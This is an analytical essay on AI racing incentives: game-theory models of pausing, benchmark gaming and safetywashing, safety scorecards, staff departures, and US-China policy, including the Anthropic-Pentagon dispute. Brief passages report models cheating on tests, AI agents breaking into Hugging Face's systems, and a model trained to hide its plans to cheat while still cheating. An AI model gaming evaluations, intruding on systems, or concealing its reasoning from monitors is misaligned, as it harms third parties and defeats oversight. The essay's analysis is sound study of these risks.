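The best reply to Grace is that the leaders of AI companies believe the prize is large and the risk small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". If an executive puts the chance of disaster at 1% and considers it nine times as bad as winning is good, racing while others stop looks better than everyone stopping. For the purposes of their own decisions, the executive would then be in a prisoner's dilemma. thezvi points out that Amodei has to take this position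 to justify Anthropic's strategy. Like Munger's surgeon, an executive may sincerely hold a belief that suits the business. If so, incentives affect the executive's estimate of the risk as well as the payoffs.

Racing needn't be a company's best response, even to a rival that is certain to race. Grace illustrates this with a rough spreadsheet model, which she offers in reply to an imagined friend who argues that if there is any hope of surviving, it matters enormously who controls the result. In the model, a company's safety work also makes its rival safer, though only half as much. In one case, badly designed AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts no effort into safety, and a company that puts all its effort into safety has no chance of winning. The company should still choose safety, because its work gets the rival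 halfway to full safety, and that benefit outweighs the lost chance of winning. Grace doesn't think the model is very good, and the result depends on the rival using the research.

Executives' statements about pausing are only weak evidence of which game they think they are in. In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well. This preference alone doesn't tell us much, because companies in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer stopping together to racing together. Hassabis's answer is more informative because the question assumed that everyone else would stop, and in a prisoner's dilemma a company would then be tempted to cheat by racing alone.

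### When a rival's stop is visible

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from the exchange at Davos and ask why companies that would prefer to stop together might fail to do so. In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. The risk of a disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits, depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

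Each firm has to compare two percentages. Suppose that another month of work would raise its profits by 2% from then on but carry a 1% chance of disaster. If its rival's technology stands still, the firm should continue, since it gains more than it loses on average. If the chance of disaster is 3%, it should stop. In symbols, the firm continues while

*π′* / *π* > *λ*,

where *π* is its profit, *π′* is how fast further work raises that profit, and *λ* is the hazard. The size of the company drops out, because a firm with larger profits has more to gain and more to lose in the same proportion.

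Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms immediately see each other stop, there is an upper limit on how far they go. The limit is the point where two firms that are level with each other would no longer gain enough from pulling ahead to justify the risk. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival would be alone at the front, where going further isn't worth the risk. Neither firm has a reason to continue past this point, even though they have signed no agreement.

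There is also a lower limit, which is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The last firm still developing has at least as much reason to continue as a firm facing such a rival, because in this model a stronger rival never makes further progress less valuable.

These limits can still allow a high risk of disaster. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms compete for shares of a market. With the values in their charts, both firms stop after running a 22% risk of disaster if a lead brings no extra market share. If a lead brings a moderate gain in share, the lower limit is a 44% risk and the upper limit is 78%, and in at least one equilibrium both firms continue to the upper limit. Perfect visibility keeps the race finite here, but it does little to protect anyone outside the two firms.

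### When the news arrives late

Companies don't see each other's decisions immediately. A company could claim to have stopped training more capable models but continue in secret, or it could stop and be unable to prove it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume a random delay before a company learns that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the company that stopped falls behind and is still in danger.

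They work through a case in which a firm's own development raises its profits at a rate of 50% per unit of time and its rival's development lowers them at a rate of 25%. The discount rate is 10%. The hazard is 1, so a disaster takes one unit of time to arrive on average. Taking the unit as a year, their formulas give these payoffs to one firm, as multiples of its current annual profit:

| | Rival stops now | Rival never stops |
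|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 10 | 0.7 |
| Never stop | 1.7 | 1.2 |

This is a stag hunt, and stopping together is by far the best outcome. But if news of a stop takes more than 15 years to arrive on average, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster. The threshold is this high because disaster is so likely in this example that continuing is worth little. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the threshold falls to 7 years.

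If the news arrives faster than this, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would rather stop second, which Fudenberg and Koh call a war of attrition. Suppose the news takes a month on average. A firm gains about 0.5 of a year's profit by stopping second rather than first, but each month that both firms continue costs each of them about 0.6 of a year's profit. Holding out for long is therefore unprofitable, and Fudenberg and Koh find that once monitoring is fast enough, the firms' average overshoot of the upper limit is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

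### Trust and monitoring

All this assumes that each firm knows the other is willing to stop under the right conditions. Fudenberg and Koh also allow some chance that the rival will never stop. If the only choices were to stop now or never, a 5% chance that the rival was stopping would be enough to make stopping worthwhile in the example above. But a firm can also keep racing and stop only after it hears that its rival has stopped. Waiting protects it from stopping alone, so both firms need more trust in each other to stop at once.

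If the news takes two years on average, their formulas produce three regions of trust:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Firms willing to stop may do so at once, or may race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Stopping first pays if the rival seems too likely to hold out, which limits the risk of an endless race |

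In the top region, more trust makes disaster less likely. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is willing to stop, two willing firms will race forever at most 4% of the time. The percentages are low because stopping together is worth far more than racing in this example. A less dangerous technology would require more trust.

Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can make restraint less likely. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the news takes three years on average to arrive, stopping together is still an equilibrium. If it takes one year, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because waiting for confirmation now does a firm so little harm that neither will stop without it. If it takes six months, a firm can gain by stopping first, since a willing rival will soon follow. A government that improved monitoring slightly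 might therefore remove the chance of restraint, but a large improvement would restore it.

As in Choi and colleagues' model, the payoffs alone don't determine the outcome. Between 9% and 17%, both racing and restraint are possible even when trust and monitoring are the same, so a forecaster would also have to know what each firm expects the other to do. A defender of the incentive claim could count those expectations among a company's incentives, but outsiders would then have to find out what executives privately believe about their rivals, which is harder than reading a financial statement.

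The model simplifies the real industry. It has only two firms, and both know the hazard exactly. The danger comes only from developing the technology, whereas real companies could also cause a disaster by running models they already have. Stopping is permanent in the model, but a real company could restart within weeks if it kept its staff and chips. It would therefore lose less by stopping, but its decision to stop would also be less convincing to rivals. Fudenberg and Koh leave for later work the question of how to sustain restraint when firms can restart.

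Some proposals for slowing AI are meant to supply the missing trust and monitoring. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a letter (reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) saying that each company and country faces intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

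Other proposals would prevent cheating as well as reveal it. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a scheme to register and inspect AI chips, the factories that make them and the data centres that house them. The chips would eventually contain software that let either the United States or China shut them down, so neither country could race alone. If the software worked, it would avoid the problem Fudenberg and Koh identify with faster monitoring, because neither country would have to rely on the other's willingness to stop.

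### The dispute over stopping alone

In autumn 2026, bloggers and AI researchers argued over what careful people should do without an agreement of this kind. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published *Against SURA*, which attacks a position he named "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Under that position, a company that takes the danger seriously should stop even if its rivals continue, its employees should quit, and a country that takes the danger seriously should restrict AI even if other countries won't.

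Alexander would still prefer a worldwide pause, and he supports Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the plan relies on the United States and China regulating AI jointly. But he thinks such a pause probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he argues, much of the remaining hope lies with careful people still working at the leading companies, who can make AI safer as it develops. If they have all left, this fallback is much weaker. thezvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, rejects much of the essay but accepts this as its strongest point.

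thezvi's own strongest premise is moral: anyone who is helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. "If I don't do it, someone else will" isn't good enough for him. He also argues that people who quit leading companies and raise the alarm do help to bring about a pause. And he distinguishes one resignation from a mass departure. He agrees that the fallback would suffer if every careful employee left, but he doesn't think it is obvious that one more departure would harm it.

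Much of the disagreement is about how well the fallback would work. Suppose that a worldwide pause has a 10% chance and would certainly prevent disaster, and that stopping alone raises that chance to 15% but cuts the fallback's chance of success by a tenth of its value. If the fallback's initial chance is 70%, stopping alone lowers the overall chance of avoiding disaster from 73% to 69%. If it is only 20%, stopping alone raises the overall chance from 28% to 30%. In this invented example, both sides should favor stopping alone if the fallback's initial chance is below about 37% and oppose it if the chance is higher.

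Alexander is optimistic about the fallback. He puts the overall chance of doom at 25% and thinks the plan without a worldwide pause would work at least 90% of the time if carried out very well. thezvi is much less certain. He lists several reasons someone might put the chance of doom above 90%, including that companies might carry out a sound safety plan badly and that people might misuse AI even if they could control it. Two people could therefore agree about how stopping alone would affect politics and the companies, but still disagree about whether to do it.

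In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when one firm stops, its rival also stops if it is willing to and hears about it. In Gan's model of three companies, when one cuts its research to the coordinated level, the other two slow down but still race. The case for stopping first is much stronger for someone who expects rivals to follow than for someone who expects them to take the departing company's customers.

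### Stopping on a condition

Besides stopping regardless of its rivals or never stopping first, a company can promise to stop if they do, or stop for a while and announce that it will resume unless they follow. In March 2026, protesters planned to ask the major AI companies to commit to stopping AI research if every other company in the world agreed to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* reported that Hassabis had informally agreed to something like this in principle. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new safety framework did not include a commitment.

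A company risks little by promising to stop if everyone else does, because the promise takes effect only when the others stop too. But each company may then wait forever for the others. Stopping temporarily risks more but gives rivals better evidence that the company is willing to stop. If two companies play the stag hunt from the start of this section once a quarter for 11 quarters, and both race throughout, each gets 11. A company that stops for the first quarter while its rival races gets 0. If the rival then joins it, the company gets 4 in each of the remaining ten quarters; otherwise it goes back to racing for 1 a quarter. The stop is worth trying if the rival has more than about a 3% chance of joining.

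That assumes the company can catch up after losing a quarter. If it falls behind for good and gets nothing from then on unless its rival joins, stopping makes sense only if the rival is at least 28% likely to join. The best argument for a temporary stop therefore applies most to a company with a comfortable lead, or to a stop so short that rivals gain little from it.

Employees might be able to arrange for AI companies to stop on the condition that rivals stop too, even where their employers can't. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that competition law makes deals between companies difficult, but that negotiations between unions get less scrutiny. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to switch to a model design that is harder to monitor, and say that Anthropic will build it first if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike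 to prevent that. If Anthropic's staff credibly said yes, OpenAI's managers could no longer use Anthropic as the reason to go ahead. Managers would have to take the strike threat seriously because top AI researchers are hard to replace, but it would work only if enough of them were willing to strike, and only against companies whose staff had organised.

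## How reputation rewards and distorts safety work

A reputation for safety is worth money to an AI company, even where no law requires safety work. Staff can put pressure on the company because the best researchers can choose where to work. Customers can favour a company they trust, regulators can supervise it less closely, and other researchers can take its work more seriously.

But all these people see only part of what the company does. They can read its policies and try its models, but they can't easily check how well it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) or how often executives overrule the safety team. Like the employer in Holmström and Milgrom's model, they can reward only what they can measure. The company also often decides which measurements they see, a problem the employer doesn't have.

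### Publishing only the best score

The clearest evidence of this concerns capability. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. If two models have scores *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first should beat the second with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)),

so a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time.

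*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests. It found that the Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The study found no academic group that did the same.

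Picking the best result raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap was probably luck, but a company could still benefit from it by publishing only the higher score. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will on average score about 20 points too high.

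They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and developers should choose the better version. It is hard to say how much selection adds in practice. Singh and colleagues' simulation doesn't make this clear, since in one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

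Companies whose models appear more often in the Arena collect more of its users' questions, which they can train on. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models shared 30%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

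Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the Arena showed its models too rarely. The Arena's organisers replied that a company isn't treated unfairly just because a rival chooses to submit more models. But the evidence from the identical copies is convincing regardless of who submitted them. Meta's reputation also suffered eventually, because users noticed that the version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard differed from the one they could download.

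### Safety scores that measure capability

A company can also gain a reputation for safety by making its models more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on the safety tests in use at the time tracked capability. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are the same and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

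| Test | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Helpful conversation | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that people prefer | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −50% |
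| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −67% |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three safety tests tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. A company could train a bigger model, score better on all three and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They point out that Google DeepMind had reported a "safety" score from part of a bias test. The test's creators had included that part only for comparison, and it had a 77% correlation with capability. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so a company choosing which tests to publicise had a reason to leave out the sycophancy test.

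An improvement on a safety test can be valuable even when scores correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for patients, whatever caused the improvement. But the company would have made the model more capable anyway, so the score is weak evidence of its safety effort. The correlations may also overstate the problem for today's leading models, because Ren and colleagues compared very small models with much larger ones, and almost any test will show a difference between those. Among models of similar capability, the same test might show which developer had been more careful.

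Later tests separate the two better. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which has the same lead author, compares what a model says under pressure with what it says without it. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 tests, and the results differ greatly between well-known models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a higher score 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models did best at resisting hidden instructions planted by attackers.

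Capability might still explain some of the differences, because OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places on cheating and both companies are at the frontier. It would be worth repeating Ren and colleagues' calculation on these results to check this. Gray Swan, whose co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes.

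### Does good practice spread?

Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", a phrase Anthropic has long used for its own strategy. The argument is that when one company adopts a good practice and gains customers or recruits as a result, its rivals are pushed to copy it. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei gave the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Some researchers joined Anthropic because it did this work, and he encouraged them to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. Those companies then built interpretability teams too.

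Safety frameworks look like a bigger success. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and several others in early 2025. One would expect this order if rivals were copying Anthropic.

But the dates also fit pressure from governments. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish one by the Paris summit of February 2025. Meta published its framework the week before the Paris summit. More recently, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, noted that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Anthropic may have given governments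 something to ask for, but other companies would then be responding to governments rather than competing with rivals for a good reputation.

Copying would be more convincing if it extended to the demanding parts of a framework, but companies have been weakening those. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A pledge to pause improves a company's reputation as soon as the company publishes it, but requires no sacrifice until a dangerous model is ready. A company that cares mainly about reputation would therefore make the pledge early and weaken it once keeping it would mean pausing.

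민 (2026), in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*, reports the institute's concern that these retreats will pressure other companies to lower their standards. If companies copy the leader, they can follow it in lowering standards as well as in raising them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that governments have not yet replaced the voluntary system with anything durable.

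The institute says it wants the index to create "reputational pressure". Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The table shows the companies' overall grades and their grades in two of the six areas.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
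| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D- | F |

Of the eight companies with two grades, one improved and four got worse. This is some evidence against the race to the top, though the grades were only half a year apart and the experts may have become stricter. The leading companies did best on sharing information and worst on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. This could be because reputation rewards visible work, but existential safety is also a harder problem.

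Rankings can give the top company only a weak incentive to improve. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4.3 and OpenAI scored 2.28, so Anthropic could have lost more than a third of a point and still come first. The lowest scores partly reflect companies not answering the institute's survey. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond, and that Mistral considers the criteria unsuited to companies that let users download their models.

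Other scorecards have similar limits. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities publish, gave companies an average of 37 points out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. This looks like a race to the top that reversed, although the 2025 edition also changed the questions and added less open companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, while the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies got zero. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had disclosed, so a zero could mean either poor security or undisclosed good security.

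The best recent case for the race to the top is Anthropic's plan, from September 2026, to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Within months, OpenAI agreed to "at least some form of embedded evaluators", according to thezvi's *AI #197*, and no law seems to have forced it to. But OpenAI had its own reasons to reassure the public, because in July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If companies that had no such incident also let evaluators in without a legal deadline, Anthropic's example is probably having an effect.

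### Staff who leave and staff who sign

Recruits can learn more about a company than most outsiders because they can ask friends who work there. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays The Wall Street Journal. Amodei's argument predicts moves like this. Four months later, in September, Coxon resigned and left the industry. He still thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI beyond human level without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

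Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested (become his to keep). Leaving then cost him money, which makes his warning more credible. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too, and he later pledged to donate his equity, according to thezvi's *AI #195*. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. His resignation is therefore evidence of what an insider expects racing to do, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had already compromised safety.

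A day after Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes his view that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, and that Anthropic isn't clearly on track to solve the problem. Hubinger stayed, and he believes the company is trying its best. Two people at the same company agreed about the risk and made opposite choices, so a forecaster who knew only Anthropic's incentives could not have predicted both.

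Unvested shares make it expensive to leave a company, especially a successful one. Suppose a researcher has $3 million of shares that will vest over the next three years. If the share price doubles, quitting costs $6 million. A rival AI company might make up the loss to hire the researcher, but a university or a charity almost certainly won't. Shares therefore discourage people from leaving the industry much more than from moving between companies. That helps Anthropic's race to the top, since staff can still leave a careless company for a careful one, but it does little for anyone who wants the whole industry to slow down.

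Once a company's shares are publicly traded, as Anthropic's have been since November 2026, staff can sell vested shares more easily, so those who stayed for the money may find it easier to leave. Unvested shares still give them a reason to stay, and staff who keep their vested shares have a reason not to say anything that would lower the price.

Signing a letter is much cheaper than quitting. For the July 2026 employee letter on pacing AI development, known as "Pacing the Frontier", thezvi reproduces an early count of signatures by company:

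| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff totals are rough figures from LinkedIn. thezvi considers the letter strong evidence of concern inside the companies, particularly because so many senior people signed. But their support also makes it weak evidence that employees are pressuring management. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it and both companies endorsed it, so employees at either company risked little by signing. The letter also didn't ask either company to change anything. The number of employees who signed a demand their own managers opposed would be a better measure of staff pressure.

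Anthropic's share may be higher because its reputation attracts people who worry about AI, or because staff sign more readily when their chief executive has signed. If the first explanation is right, reputation has a lasting effect, because a company that recruits worried people will find it harder to ignore safety later.

### Safety work that hides warning signs

Publicly visible accidents change how much a reputation for safety is worth. The attack on Hugging Face made safety work more commercially valuable because it gave customers and governments a new reason to ask how well companies controlled their agents. In his resignation post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, Coxon argued that warnings like this attack had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on a slower pace.

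Some people who work on AI safety conclude that if it takes visible incidents to make companies and governments act, safety work that prevents small incidents also removes some of the pressure to prevent large ones. A charity that funds such work may mostly be replacing money that companies would otherwise have spent.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that ten more visible incidents a year lead companies to spend another $100 million on safety, and that each $100 million prevents ten incidents. If a charity then pays for $100 million of similar work, incidents fall, so companies cut back and some incidents return. In the end, there are five fewer incidents than before the charity paid, and companies spend $50 million less, so total spending has risen by only half of what the charity paid. If companies responded four times as strongly to incidents,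 it would rise by only a fifth.

So the charity's money achieves less than it seems to, but it isn't wasted. The result is worse if the work only makes incidents harder to notice. For example, developers might train a model to stop writing down its plans to cheat while it continues to cheat. In the first version of the charity example, companies would again cut $50 million, and this time no useful work would replace it.

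The argument doesn't apply to all safety work. Research on how to verify a treaty, or on controlling much more capable systems, has little effect on how many incidents people see this year, so it shouldn't make companies relax. The argument also doesn't apply once AI systems are capable enough that a single failure could be irreversible, because preventing that failure is worth more than any lesson people could learn from it. Nobody knows exactly when that point will come, which is a good reason to prevent small failures even when they could serve as warnings.

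The argument also assumes that people learn the right lesson. After several incidents that did little lasting damage, customers might decide that AI accidents are tolerable. Companies might fix the fault that embarrassed them without fixing its cause. The people whose systems an agent breaks into also haven't agreed to be part of a warning.

Companies could publish the failures they catch in testing, which would provide warnings before any damage occurs. Concern for reputation discourages this when disclosure is voluntary, because the company that reports the most failures can look the least safe. If every company had to report failures in the same way, honest reporting would hurt a company's reputation much less.

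## How national rivalry reaches the companies

AI companies compete with one another, and so do their governments, above all the United States and China. A government that wants its country to lead can change what companies earn, what they can buy, how fast they can build and which rules they have to follow.

### Contracts, chips, permits and rules

Military and intelligence contracts are the most direct channel. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Such contracts pay for work that ordinary customers don't need, like running models on classified networks. The sums are small for a frontier company, since $200 million is about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue as of February 2026, but a government can also punish a supplier that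 displeases it.

Export controls change who can buy chips. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Nvidia can still sell China its second-tier H200 chip under licence. The controls reduce Nvidia's sales but shield American AI developers from Chinese competitors. They also give Chinese companies a reason to design their own chips and train models with less computing power.

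A government can also help companies build sooner. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to offer federal land for them. If a data centre would bring in $2 billion a year, getting its permit six months earlier is worth up to $1 billion in revenue, five times the ceiling on each of the military contracts. But the order can't make a local utility connect the site any faster.

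The last channel is light regulation. In January 2025, President Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Companies could still run the tests, but they no longer had to explain to officials why they had skipped any. It is hard to know how much of this leniency comes from rivalry with China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output next year. A government that depended on this spending for growth would hesitate to slow it even without competition from China.

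### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use Claude under their contract. Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use" because it didn't want a supplier deciding which operations it could carry out.

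Both sides had more at stake than the contract. Anthropic could have kept the government's goodwill by giving in, but that would have damaged its reputation among staff and customers who valued its limits. The department stood to gain the freedom to use Claude as it chose and a precedent for its other suppliers, but it would lose a model it was already using if the talks failed.

Anthropic didn't give in, and on 27 February, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that they would cut the company off. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them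 in department work. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries.

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked one designation, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the government's behaviour inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force it to supply its technology. Officials had also kept discussing possible uses of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

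On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that this second law covers a supplier that manipulates how its product works, whatever its motives, and that training Claude to refuse tasks could qualify. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security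 threat".

Anthropic therefore remains banned from defence work under one law, although it won under the other. It has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The contract's value would have been a poor predictor of how this dispute went. The contract was small enough for Anthropic to give up, but the punishment went far beyond losing it, and Anthropic still kept its limits. It could do this because most of its customers were elsewhere and its revenue kept growing quickly. A company that sold mainly to the military would have found it much harder to refuse.

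The department found another supplier within hours. If OpenAI's terms allowed the uses that Anthropic had refused, Anthropic's refusal changed only who did the work. A forecaster who looked only at the state's demand could have predicted that some company would meet it, but not which one.

The dispute may also affect companies that had no part in it. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that the appeals ruling discourages developers from adopting safeguards and that shutting out a leading company weakens the United States in its competition with China. Both sides in the case could therefore appeal to national security.

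### Companies that cite China

Companies also use the rivalry to influence governments. In 2025, OpenAI told the US government that restricting training on copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

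Companies usually draw conclusions from the rivalry that suit their business. Nvidia has argued that exporting chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Anthropic, which competes with those developers, has argued for stricter export controls. Both companies may be sincere, but neither argument is good evidence about China. Anthropic's argument is a little more credible because the company stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, which cost it revenue, though this also denied its models to competitors.

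China's efforts justify dropping a safety rule only if the rule would delay American companies enough to matter. If the United States is nine months ahead and a testing rule delays it by one month, it is still eight months ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a larger lead lets the leader take more care, so "we're winning" is an argument for more testing. Trump has claimed that the United States is leading "by a lot" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks this confidence gives Trump more room to approve talks with China, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

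### What China is pursuing

The China argument also depends on what China is trying to do, and specialists disagree about that. Many of the targets in its government's ambitious plans concern using AI throughout the economy. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, for example, sets a target for adoption of AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Some Chinese companies have aims closer to those of OpenAI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described superintelligence as the eventual aim.

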